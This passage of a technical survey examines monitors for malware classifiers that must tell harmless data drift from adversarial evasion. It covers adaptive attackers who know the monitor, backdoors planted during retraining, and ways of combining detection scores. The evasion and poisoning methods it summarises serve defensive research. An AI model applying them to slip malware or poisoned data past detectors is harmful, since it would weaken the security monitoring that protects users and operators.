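The third claim has some experimental support. In Rabanser and colleagues' image experiments, one test on classifier outputs detected both natural and adversarial shifts at the same significance level. A detector that judges files one at a time has a harder task because its false-positive rate must be very low.

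Suppose a monitor's scores for ordinary files follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Drifted files score 3 points higher on average and adversarial files 1 point higher, with the same spread.

| Files | AUROC against ordinary files | Flagged above 2.88 | Flagged above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | – | 0.2% | 16% |
| Drifted | 0.98 | 55% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 0.76 | 3% | 50% |

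The statistic responds to both drifted and adversarial files, so the second claim holds. But at the threshold that keeps false flags at 0.2%, the detector misses 97% of the adversarial files. Lowering the threshold enough to catch half of them would wrongly flag about 8,000 files a week on a stream the size of EMBER2024.

Harmless drift makes this worse because it also moves the scores of ordinary files. If an update to a popular software library raised those scores by only half a point, the false-flag rate at the stricter threshold would rise from 0.2% to almost 0.9%, or from about 100 files a week to 440. The operator could recalibrate the threshold on recent files, but those may already include the attacks.

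Rejectron has a similar drawback. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the share of new files it rejects is at most the share of old files it rejects plus the total variation distance between the two populations. If the distance is 0.3 and Rejectron rejects 1% of old files, it may reject up to 31% of new ones. They do not try to limit rejections of new files to a fixed share, because a classifier sometimes should abstain on many of them. A team that can review only a fixed number of files may be unable to check all the rejected ones.

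Drift and attacks can also push a statistic in opposite directions. Under drift, entropy was higher on average for the files that the Android detectors misclassified, but the stronger attack in Li, Qiu and colleagues' experiments reduced it to nearly zero. A cutoff for high entropy therefore can't catch both, and a cutoff for unusually low entropy would flag the many ordinary files that the classifier labels with high confidence.

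Choosing features for the statistic that improve detection of one change may worsen detection of another. Li, Lu and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average by restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions most useful for detecting a given image collection, but the directions that worked best for one collection made detection of others worse. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' "unified" detector needed different weights for different tasks.

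### Attackers who know about the monitor

An adaptive attacker knows that a monitor exists and takes it into account. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers by how much they know about the monitor. Some know only the classifier. Others know the type of monitor and the features it uses, but not its training data, so they have to estimate how it behaves. Attackers with perfect knowledge have the monitor's design, training data and outputs.

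Malware authors already adapt to the defences they can observe. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that they often submit early versions of their malware to public scanners and revise it until no product detects it. An internal monitor that never publishes its verdicts gives them less information, although they can still learn from which files get through.

The main reason to think attackers might fail is that malware has to keep working. Changing an image's pixels still leaves an image, but most changes to a compiled program break it. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assume that an attacker can safely change only 17 of the 2,381 features in the BODMAS format. They also assume that attackers can raise feature values but not lower them, since adding something to a program is easier than removing something it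 needs. The other 2,364 features would then keep their values from the original malware, and a monitor could check them for signs of malware.

However, the classifier also uses those 2,364 features, and attackers can still evade it, so the monitor would have to make better use of them than the classifier does. The figure of 17 also describes edits to a finished file, whereas a malware author with the source code can rebuild the whole program. On Android, the same researchers set no comparable limit and let the attacker add any of 16,978 features.

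Experiments with adaptive attackers give the fourth claim little support. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that ten detectors for adversarial images all failed against attackers who took them into account. For malware, Yang and colleagues found that evading both a drift detector and the classifier is harder than evading the classifier alone, but still possible. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found that evasion success and drift signals rose together.

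The two malware studies suggest that attackers find it harder to evade a classifier when they must also evade a monitor. The fourth claim is stronger because it requires that no working malware can both evade the classifier and stay below the monitor's threshold. Lowering the threshold makes this more plausible but produces more false flags, which makes the third claim less plausible.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

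*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone who can detect adversarial examples within a given distance of a clean input can also classify them correctly within half that distance, though the classification may be very slow. Researchers have often assumed that detection is much easier than correct classification.

Tramèr considers a detector that labels inputs but may also reject them. It is robust at distance ε around an original input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives an answer:

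1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, copy its label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and copy the label of that one. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved a malicious file x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input x′ first, but x′ and x are both within ε/2 of x̂, so x′ is within ε of x. The detector accepted x′, so by assumption it labelled x′ correctly. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every version of x within ε/2.

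Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that can detect two flipped bits in a message can correct one by finding the nearest valid message.

The search makes the classifier slow. Grosse and colleagues' tests used 955 Drebin features. If distance is the number of features that differ and ε is 10, the search covers every vector within five changes of the input, or about 6.6 trillion vectors. At a million vectors a second, a full search would take 76 days per file.

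The result matters because robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, and Tramèr argues that the obstacle seems to be a lack of data more than of computing power. It is therefore extraordinary to claim a detector that implies a far better classifier, even a slow one. He checked 14 published image detectors this way, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied 81% in a setting where the best was 59%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which may explain their good results.

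Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector robust at ε, though this detector is also slow. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the size of the perturbation that a model can withstand. If the best trainable classifier withstands any five feature changes, a detector might withstand ten, but there is no reason to expect fifty.

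### Distance between programs

The theorem holds for any metric, which is a measure of distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The effort of changing a program may not be a metric. If attackers can add features but not remove them, they can turn the original malware into the altered version but can't change it back.

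The proof fails for a detector that is robust only against added features, the only change a realistic attacker can make. To undo an attack, Tramèr's classifier would have to search vectors with some features removed, without knowing which ones the attacker had added. Some of these vectors would lack features of the original malware. The detector's guarantee doesn't cover those vectors, so the detector might accept one and label it benign.

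Distance is also a poor guide to whether two programs do the same thing. In an earlier example, two versions of one malicious app differed in 50 features, while a malicious and a harmless messaging app differed in five. No detector can be robust at a distance of 50 here, because it would have to accept the harmless app as benign and also reject it or call it malicious, since it lies within 50 features of malware. A detector robust at a distance of four avoids this contradiction, but its guarantee wouldn't cover the next version of the same malware.

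Robustness measured in feature space may also not carry over to real files. Li, Akil and Bertino found that adversarial training on older, well-labelled files was essential for protecting drift-adaptive detectors against feature-space attacks. The same kind of training only slightly improved robustness against attacks that changed the program itself, and it made the detectors much worse on unaltered files. One detector with no added defence already resisted the program-level attacks fairly well.

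Tramèr's theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a malware monitor that claims robustness to any change within a given distance in feature space. But we can't use it to determine whether the attacker's need to keep a program working gives defenders an advantage they lack with images.

### When one warning is enough

The fifth claim is that a single warning tells the operator enough to respond. This holds if drift and attacks call for the same first step, such as withholding the verdict and sending the file to an analyst, or if the operator can find the cause in time and within the review budget. Otherwise, the operator has to guess, and the claim holds only if a wrong guess does little damage. Retraining on files that an attacker supplied, or searching for an attacker after an ordinary software update, may be serious mistakes.

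The warning must also identify particular files. An alarm about a batch does not do this by itself, but *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can in principle be made to. The paper converts algorithms that either reject a whole batch or label it with few errors into algorithms that reject single inputs. A batch test that can distinguish new data from old using m inputs yields a test on one input that does better than guessing by an amount proportional to 1/m. The conversion strengthens this weak test by dividing the data into regions and running the original algorithm again in each.

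Like Goldwasser and colleagues, Klivans and colleagues assume that the labelling rule stays the same. They also show that both tasks are computationally hard. Even for classifiers as simple as a weighted sum, an efficient algorithm that worked for every training distribution would solve a learning problem that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. One way around this is to give the algorithm labels for inputs of its choice before the new data arrive. For malware, that would mean paying analysts to label those files.

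### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliar files

Some researchers would drop the first claim and have the monitor predict the classifier's errors, whatever their cause. In selective classification, for example, a classifier may abstain, and researchers judge it by how many verdicts it gives and how many of those are wrong. Under this approach, drift and attacks need nothing in common except that both lead to wrong verdicts.

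In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) defend this view for images. They point out that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar data begin, so it is clearer to ask whether a prediction is wrong. When they brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. A detector that treated the first step as unfamiliar would reject many photographs that the classifier gets right.

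They also tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help, simulating one from the known origin of each image. The tests combined 27 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections with two classifiers. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted or adversarial versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct predictions. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were judged by the errors they caught or the unfamiliar images they caught.

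The same approach would resolve several hard cases in malware detection. It would flag an old family that resembles benign software, but not a new family that the classifier already catches. Nobody would have to decide whether a packed file is drift or an attack. The approach is less useful to analysts who want to discover new families, since it would ignore the ones that the classifier detects by luck.

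But choosing a better target for a detector does not improve the statistic it uses. Guérin and colleagues note that the same monitors can serve either purpose. One of the simplest, which flags images whose features fall outside the range of the training data, caught 75% of errors on average, and 68% of its flags were correct. Fitting it only to training images that the classifier had labelled correctly raised the share of errors caught to 77%.

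Confident errors remain the main difficulty. A malware classifier has only two verdicts, so if a monitor could reliably identify the wrong ones, the operator could reverse them and have a nearly perfect classifier. A realistic monitor can only mark verdicts that are more likely than usual to be wrong. Under drift, many errors fall among the marked verdicts, but an adaptive attacker will look for errors among the unmarked ones.

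## Telling an attack from ordinary change

When a detector flags files, the operator's best response depends on the cause. Drift calls for new labels and retraining. An attack also calls for blocking the files, finding out what else the attacker has sent, and perhaps adding features that the attacker has not learned to imitate. Mistaking an attack for drift is more dangerous than the reverse, because the operator may train the next classifier on the attacker's files.

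### How retraining can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose 20 training files use a certain code library and half of them are malicious. An attacker adds the library to 80 malicious files, the classifier classifies them as benign, and the operator retrains it with all 80 labeled benign. Now 90 of the 100 files with the library are labeled benign, so the new classifier treats the library as a sign that a file is benign.

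Many stream monitors respond to change in two stages, as Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. After a warning, the system stores recent files and trains a new classifier on them in the background. If the change grows large enough, the new classifier replaces the old one. An attacker who supplies many of the files that arrive between the warning and the replacement can influence what the new classifier learns.

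Korycki and Krawczyk use the term "adversarial concept drift" for false data that an attacker injects to make a data stream appear to change. The false data can trigger retraining when nothing real has changed, or slow the system's adaptation to a real change. They argue that existing drift detectors can't tell adversarial drift from real drift, because the detectors' designers assumed that every change comes from the source of the data.

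Yudin, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can hide a few planted files in a batch of drifted ones. The drifted files set off the alarm that triggers retraining, so the attacker doesn't have to, and the planted files enter the new training data with them. Yudin and colleagues therefore want operators to retrain on drifted files and discard adversarial ones, which requires telling the two apart.

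### When a correct label is enough

There is a good case for ignoring why a flagged file looks unusual. An analyst who examines the file and finds malware can label it correctly without knowing the cause. Once correctly labeled, even an attacker's file helps the next classifier catch similar files. The BODMAS classifier, for example, stayed accurate with a small number of new labels each month, and nobody had to establish why the files had changed.

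This works only if the labels are reliable. He et al. note that systems that retrain on their own verdicts can reinforce their mistakes, even without an attacker. They also tested the effect of wrong labels by retraining a classifier of Android malware families on 50 newly labelled apps. Its accuracy was 86% with correct labels and 76% when 6% of the labels were wrong. An attacker could do more damage than these errors did, by crafting files that are mislabelled where it helps the attacker most.

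Even with correct labels, retraining on the same features fails if those features no longer separate the classes. If 10 malicious files have the same feature vector as 90 benign ones, a classifier must either miss the 10 or wrongly flag the 90. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) discusses attackers who learn enough about a classifier to imitate benign files this closely. The defender then has to collect new features.

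Backdoor attacks are another exception. The attacker plants a pattern in benign files, so an analyst who labels them "benign" is right. A classifier trained on them learns to associate the pattern with harmless software and later accepts malware that carries it. In Android experiments by Yudin and colleagues, 59% to 73% of such malware got past four classifiers that were still at least 98% accurate on ordinary test files.

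An analyst can therefore ignore the cause if someone checks every file used for retraining, the malware still differs from benign software in some feature, and nobody has planted a pattern in the benign files. The first condition depends on the budget, but the other two are hard to verify without asking whether an attacker is involved.

### Which files changed, and how fast

A shift in benign software is evidence against an attack. Sethi and Kantardzic give three properties of adversarial drift: it affects only malicious files, it depends on the classifier in use, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. If benign files change the same way as malicious ones, the likely cause is a new platform or compiler. To check this, an operator needs files known to be benign, such as new versions of programs from trusted publishers.

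The reverse inference, from a change in malware alone to an attack, is much weaker, because malware often changes alone when no one is attacking the classifier. Botacin (2025), in *Malware Detection under Concept Drift*, measured detection separately for benign and malicious files and found, much as Chow's team had, that drift in the malware caused the overall decline.

A change seen only in malware is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose attacks always leave benign files unchanged, and 80% of ordinary changes do too. An operator who initially puts the probability of an attack at 10% should raise it to only about 12% after seeing that benign files have not changed.

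The direction of the change may be more informative. Botacin distinguishes malware that moves towards the classifier's decision boundary from malware that moves away from it or alongside it. Only movement towards the boundary risks wrong verdicts, and evasion would also produce this movement. But ordinary development can move malware the same way by chance, and Botacin uses the distinction to time retraining, not to identify attackers. Retraining as soon as a class changed gave better F1 scores than waiting for overall accuracy to fall, but it took 13 rounds of retraining instead of 5 on the Drebin data, and about seven and a half times the computing time. Long labelling delays cancelled the benefit.

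Pace is another possible clue. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another from a certain file onwards. In gradual drift, old and new kinds of files alternate, and the probability that file j is of the new kind rises according to

α_j = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the change. If it starts at file 1,000 and ends at file 3,000, a quarter of the files around number 1,500 are of the new kind.

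Kalný and colleagues found signs that malware families change gradually. They trained small decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 and measured how much the trees' rules changed. For trees that separated one family from another, using two-month periods, the best measure of rule change had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy in the next period. For trees that separated a family from benign files, the best average correlation had a magnitude of about 0.2 with two-month periods and 0.11 with two-week periods. They conclude that drift accumulates slowly, although two-week periods also contain fewer files, which makes the results noisier.

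A sudden change is still poor evidence of an attack. A new malware family can appear suddenly, and an attacker who expects monitoring can release altered files slowly. The families studied also differed too much for one standard to fit them all. One measure of rule change correlated with the change in accuracy at 0.8 for wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, though each correlation came from only a few periods.

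### A shared family or a shared tool

If the flagged files belong to one new family, its newness is the simplest explanation for the flags. If they come from several unrelated families but have the same unusual feature, their developers may share a packer or an evasion tool. Rules that analysts can read would help them find such a feature.

Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, learn short if-then rules that separate a malware family from benign files, then learn a second set of rules from later members of the family. They apply both sets to the same files and measure the distance between them as the share of files that the two sets classify differently. For example, if the old rules label files 1, 2 and 4 out of five as members and the new rules label files 1, 4 and 5, the sets differ on two files and the distance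 is 0.4. An analyst can then read the rules to see which feature values changed.

In this experiment, an evasion tool produced the "later" files, and the method was 92% accurate overall. It made no errors on the Agensla and Mokes families, but it made 18 errors in 80 runs on DCRat. The alarm threshold was halfway between the average distances for unaltered and altered files, so an operator would need examples of the attack to set it.

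The tool left traces in the rules, but the experiment included no later versions by the malware's own developers for comparison. Jurečková and Jureček also compared each family only with itself. All six families had gone through the same tool, so searching for changes common to them would have directly tested whether rules can reveal a shared tool.

Kalný and colleagues study the ordinary change that is missing here, but they use different families, features and rules, so the two sets of results can't show whether an attack changes rules more than normal development does. They leave a controlled test with adversarial files to future work.

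### The features behind a flag

An attack on a classifier should mostly change features that affect its verdict. Developers making ordinary changes have no reason to favour those features. An operator could therefore check whether the features that explain why the detector flagged a sample are also the ones the classifier weights most heavily.

CADE, the contrastive detector described earlier, produces such explanations. It finds the known class nearest to the flagged file x and takes a typical training file r from that class. It then searches for a short list of features whose values it can copy from r to bring the flagged file close to the centre of the class:

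x′ = x · (1 − m) + r · m,

where m is 1 for each copied feature and 0 for the others. If x is (1, 0, 1, 1), r is (1, 1, 0, 1) and m is (0, 0, 1, 0), then x′ is (1, 0, 0, 1). If this one replacement removes most of the distance, the third feature explains the flag.

He and colleagues, who built DREAM, tested CADE's explanations on the Drebin data. Copying the features CADE chose removed 97% of the distance on average, but the resulting files still looked unusual by DREAM's score, which takes the classifier into account. Only 17% of training files scored at least as high, compared with 33% when DREAM chose the features. Using DREAM's own score favours DREAM, but the result fits the group's objection that CADE works independently of the classifier, so the features that explain its flags may not be the ones that matter to the classifier's verdict.

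DREAM also explains its flags in terms of behaviour. Its autoencoder reserves part of the embedding for ten malicious behaviours, such as stealing private data or controlling the phone remotely. Training penalises the network each time it wrongly predicts whether an app has one of these behaviours. An analyst can correct a flagged app's family and behaviour labels, and DREAM then updates the classifier and the detector together.

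With these corrections, DREAM needed fewer newly labelled apps than ordinary retraining. On the Drebin data, DREAM reached an F1 score of 0.93 with 20 apps. Ordinary retraining reached 0.53 with the same number and needed 100 to reach 0.92. In the test with 6% wrong labels, DREAM's accuracy was 98%, compared with 76% for ordinary retraining. The comparison counts only labelled apps, so it leaves out any extra time analysts would spend on behaviours.

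Behaviours might also help to identify the cause of a change. If an app has a new behaviour, its developers have probably changed what the malware does. If its behaviour is familiar but its features have changed, someone may have repackaged or disguised it. He et al. did not test this idea, and they excluded deliberate attacks from their study. DREAM infers behaviours from features that an attacker can alter, so an analyst would have to confirm them by examining the app.

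Comparing changed features with the classifier's weights can also mislead. When criminals move from premium text messages to bank fraud, their apps stop calling sendSMS, and so lose one of the strongest signs of malware in Drebin, even though nobody was trying to evade Drebin. Alharbi and Syed also warn that attackers can manipulate explanations, and they cite a study of memory and network data in which altered inputs received different explanations even when the verdict stayed the same.

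### Two independent sets of features

Attackers who learn about a classifier by observing its verdicts can learn only about the features it uses. Sethi and Kantardzic base a monitor on this limit. In their simplest example, benign files have the features (1, 1) and malicious files have (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker learns to produce (1, 1), the same features as a benign file. If it uses only the first, the attacker learns that the first must be 1 but cannot discover whether the second matters. Many attack files will then be (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the training data.

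Their system ranks the features by importance and assigns them alternately to two models. One produces the public classifications, and the other stays hidden. The system tracks how often the two disagree. Otherwise it works like their earlier monitor of margin density, which requests labels only after an unusual change.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four datasets, with an attack that began halfway through each stream. The simulated attacker could see the classifier's verdicts and avoided files that the classifier was likely to be uncertain about. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole stream.

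| Data | No retraining | Margin density | Two feature sets | Every file labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Margin density missed all four attacks because they fell outside the classifier's region of uncertainty. The system detected all four using the two feature sets, and needed labels for only 2.5% of the files. The results also support ignoring whether the cause is an attack or ordinary change, since correct labels restored most of the accuracy.

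Disagreement between the models also helped the defender choose which files to label. In an artificial stream with 5% malicious files, the defender could label 25 of the 500 files that followed an alarm. Choosing them at random gave a labelled set that was 4% malicious and an F1 score of 0.66. Choosing up to half of them from files on which the models disagreed raised the malicious share to 48% and the F1 score to 0.84.

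Splitting the features in two weakens the public classifier. On five security datasets, the split lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points, measured on the weaker half. The defender also has to decide whether to redo the split after each attack. Doing so usually gave better classifiers, but it exposes the hidden features to an attacker who keeps watching.

None of these tests shows that disagreement identifies an attack, because the benign files never changed and only the attacker changed the malicious ones. An Android update that adds new permissions could alter an app's manifest but not its code, and a model that uses the manifest might then disagree with one that uses the code about harmless apps. Malware authors who rebuild a whole program may also change both the manifest and the code at once.

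### How the hard cases would score

The table applies the five kinds of evidence to the six hard cases from earlier and, for comparison, to normal development of a known family. Entries marked "tested" have some experimental support, and the rest are inferences.

| Case | Benign files shift too? | Pace | Shared family or tool? | Mostly features the classifier relies on? | Feature sets disagree more? |
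| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A known family develops normally | No | Gradual (tested) | Family | Varies | Unclear |
| A new Android version changes every app | Yes | Gradual | Neither | No | Perhaps |
| A new family that the classifier catches | No | Often sudden | Family | No | Perhaps |
| An old family that resembles benign software | No | No change | Family | No change | No |
| A packer meant to defeat signatures | Only if benign developers adopt it | Sudden for each author | Tool | Not especially | Perhaps |
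| Many authors copy one evasion tool | No | Sudden, then spreading | Tool (traces tested within families) | Yes | Yes, unless the tool disguises both sets |
| An altered file lands among benign apps | No | A single file has no pace | Neither | Yes | Yes, if one set stayed hidden (tested, but not on malware) |

The Android update is the easiest case to recognise, because benign files change too. The packer and the copied evasion tool are the hardest to separate, because they differ mainly in whether the change disproportionately affects features the classifier relies on. None of the studies described here measured that for both. Most of the evidence is unavailable for a single altered file, because the pace of change and the use of shared tools are visible only across many files.

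### Tests that include both causes

Most of these methods have been tested on either ordinary change or attacks, but not both. Kalný et al. and He et al. tested theirs on ordinary change, while Sethi and Kantardzic, and Jurečková and Jureček, tested theirs on attacks.

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector for streams that may contain both attacks and ordinary change. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the recent stream and tries to reconstruct each new example from it. Reconstruction errors rise when the stream changes. Training limits the influence of corrupted examples so that planted data doesn't distort the description. They report that the detector was highly robust on both fully labeled streams and streams with only a few labels.

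Some attacks plant individual false examples, while others imitate a whole new concept. Limiting the influence of odd examples is better suited to the first kind, because a consistent false concept looks much like a real one. A new malware family may also begin as a handful of odd files, so a detector that discounts such files could be slow to react to it.

Yudin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of attacks and ordinary change in malware. They trained classifiers to contain a backdoor, then compared malware carrying the planted pattern with files from families or applications absent from training. They used 152,188 AndroZoo apps from 2015 and 2016 and a collection of network traffic from ordinary applications and botnets.

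The method adds increasing amounts of noise to a file's features and records how much the classifier's raw malware score changes. The score should change most for backdoored files, because noise should destroy the planted pattern and reverse the verdict. It should change less for unfamiliar files and least for familiar ones.

The network results fit this prediction when Gmail was the unfamiliar traffic. At one level of noise, the score changed by about 225% for backdoored traffic, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When the botnet Tinba was the unfamiliar traffic, backdoored traffic still stood out, but Tinba looked like familiar traffic. On Android, the score again changed most for backdoored apps and second most for unfamiliar apps.

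Detectors built for one cause did badly in the same study. An earlier detector of backdoored inputs, DUBIOUS, caught 96% of the backdoored traffic, but its overall error rate was 32%, which rose to 72% when the test included unfamiliar Gmail traffic. In CADE's embedding, unfamiliar and backdoored apps were scattered through the same regions, so distance could not separate them. This is consistent with the bachelor's thesis in which CADE flagged adversarial malware, because a score can respond to two causes without distinguishing them.

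Yudin and colleagues call their results preliminary. Leaving out a family imitates the arrival of something new, but not the slow changes that affect most software over several years. The published figures are averages over groups of files and don't show how many individual Android apps a threshold would misjudge. The researchers also chose the noise to suit the files, taking replacement values from malware for the network traffic and from benign apps for the Android malware. An operator couldn't choose the noise this way because they wouldn't know which kind of file had arrived.

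The method also depends on a planted pattern that noise can destroy, and an evasion attack on a clean classifier leaves no such pattern. If the attacker has pushed a file far into the benign region, as in the stronger attack by Li and colleagues, noise might affect it no more than it affects a harmless file.

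## Building and testing a combined monitor

A monitor for both drift and attacks doesn't have to rely on one statistic. An operator can choose between three designs:

- A single score s(x) with one threshold t. The monitor flags a file x if s(x) > t, whatever made the file unusual.
- Several scores joined by a rule. The monitor computes s₁(x) to s_k(x), and the rule turns them into one decision.
- Separate detectors with a shared review queue. A drift detector and an attack detector each apply their own threshold, and both send flags to the same analysts, marked with the detector's name.

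A single score is the easiest to calibrate, but it misses any drifted or adversarial file that doesn't change the score. Combining several scores catches some of these files, though each extra score can add false flags. Separate detectors give analysts a hint about why a file was flagged, but the operator has to divide the review budget between them.

### Rules for joining scores

The monitor first converts each score to a conformal p-value, using ordinary files for calibration, because raw scores such as a distance of 4 and an entropy of 0.7 are not comparable.

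The either-one rule flags a file if any score passes its threshold. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary files and their mistakes are independent, the rule wrongly flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of them. If they catch 60% and 50% of altered malware, again independently, the rule catches 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of it.

To keep the monitor's total false-positive rate within 0.2%, the Bonferroni correction allows each of two scores a rate of 0.1%. The total stays within the limit however the scores are related, but the monitor loses sensitivity when they flag many of the same files. Two copies of the same score would wrongly flag only 0.1% of ordinary files, half of what the operator allowed.

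Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all k scores:

X = −2 · Σ ln p_i

For ordinary files with independent p-values, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. With two scores, the combined p-value is q · (1 − ln q), where q = p₁ · p₂.

| Two p-values | Combined, Bonferroni | Combined, Fisher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 and 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| 0.001 and 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

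Fisher's method gives the stronger signal when both scores are mildly unusual, and Bonferroni does when only one responds. If a monitor pairs a drift score with an attack score, only one will often respond, which favours Bonferroni.

Fisher's method also relies heavily on the scores being independent. If an operator fed it two copies of one score and set the target false-alarm rate at 0.2%, the monitor would wrongly flag about 1.5% of ordinary files. On a stream the size of EMBER2024, that is more than 700 files a week instead of 100. Real scores are not identical, but they are correlated because they come from the same features.

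A learned combiner is a model that takes the scores as inputs and learns how much weight to give each. Training can reveal that two scores overlap, but it usually requires examples of what the combiner should detect. Lee and colleagues' weights and Grosse and colleagues' outlier class also required such examples, and both could fail on attacks unlike those examples.

With any of these rules, the operator can run the finished monitor on held-out ordinary files and adjust the threshold until the monitor flags only the permitted share of them. This corrects for dependence between the scores, but only until drift changes the ordinary files.

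### Joined tests on batches

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, examined whether combining tests detects more kinds of change than using a single test. They used 21 tabular datasets, none about malware, and ten types of simulated change, two of them adversarial. One test compared the classifier's predictions on old and new data, and another compared the features. They combined these two with a Bonferroni correction. As a learned combiner, they trained a second classifier to tell old data from new using both features and predictions.

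The table shows how often each method detected some of the changes in batches of 1,000 examples.

| Change | Predictions | Features | Both, Bonferroni | Learned combiner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 34% | 1% |
| Slight random noise | 74% | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Examples with low feature values made rarer | 42% | 71% | 72% | 17% |
| One adversarial attack | 21% | 43% | 45% | 47% |
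| Another adversarial attack | 72% | 77% | 98% | 72% |

The joined test was at least as good as either single test on all ten changes. The learned combiner was less reliable, although it received the same information.

Part of the joined test's lead may come from a better threshold, because the joined tests in the table use an adjusted significance level and the single tests do not. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt set this level by comparing random splits of the original data 100 times and choosing the value that would raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons. For the test on predictions in two-class datasets, it averaged 0.089, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni.

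The simulated attacks altered at least a quarter of the examples. In malware monitoring, the altered share would usually be much smaller, and the ordinary files would make an attack harder to detect.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also show that tests on a classifier's predictions weaken as the classifier gets worse, which matters for a monitor that has to work during drift. In the earlier example of black-box shift detection, the share of flagged files rose by 9.3 percentage points when the share of malware rose by 10. If that classifier got worse until it flagged only 40% of malware and 5% of benign files, the same change would raise the share of flagged files by only 3.5 points. A test would need about seven times as many files to detect it.

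### Combining the layers of a network

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, join scores from within one neural network to check single inputs. At each layer, their monitor finds the new input's k nearest neighbours among labelled examples and counts how many belong to each class. It then measures how far these counts depart from the usual ones for the predicted class:

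T = Σ k_i · ln(k_i / (k · π_i)), over all classes i,

where k_i is the number of neighbours from class i and π_i is the usual share. Suppose files that a classifier calls benign usually have 90% benign neighbours. A new file with nine benign neighbours out of ten has a T of 0, while one with five has a T of 5.1.

The monitor converts each layer's test statistic T to a p-value and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. That method assumes the p-values are independent, but layers of one network are far from independent, so Raghuram and colleagues also offer the harmonic mean of the p-values, which can be used when they are dependent. They set the final threshold based on the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs.

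Although they call the framework general, they use different final scores for the two problems. The score for unfamiliar inputs is −ln p, where p is the joined p-value for the predicted class. The score for attacks is the logarithm of q/p, where q is the highest joined p-value among the other classes. They reason that an altered input should still resemble its true class in some layers, while an unfamiliar input need not resemble any class. The table applies both scores to invented files classified as benign.

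| File | Benign p-value | Malicious p-value | Attack score | Unfamiliarity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary benign file | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.1 | 0.5 |
| Altered malware | 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| New malware family | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.6 |

The unfamiliarity score flags both malicious files, and the attack score separates them. This would help an operator with a shared queue, but only if the altered malware still looks malicious somewhere in the network. Unaltered malware that the classifier misses could also get a fairly high attack score.

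Raghuram and colleagues tested the monitor only on images. It beat five other detectors in almost every test against attacks, including an attack by someone who knew the network fully and the monitor partly. On unfamiliar images, it beat two methods that, like it, were trained without examples of such images, but it did worse than the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained with them.

### A detector built into a malware classifier

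*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) builds an attack detector into an Android malware classifier. The system gives the classifier's verdict unless that verdict is "benign" and the detector's score for the app is above a threshold. In that case, it returns "not sure" and the app needs further analysis. A "malicious" verdict stands whatever the score, so analysts spend no time on apps that the classifier already blocks.

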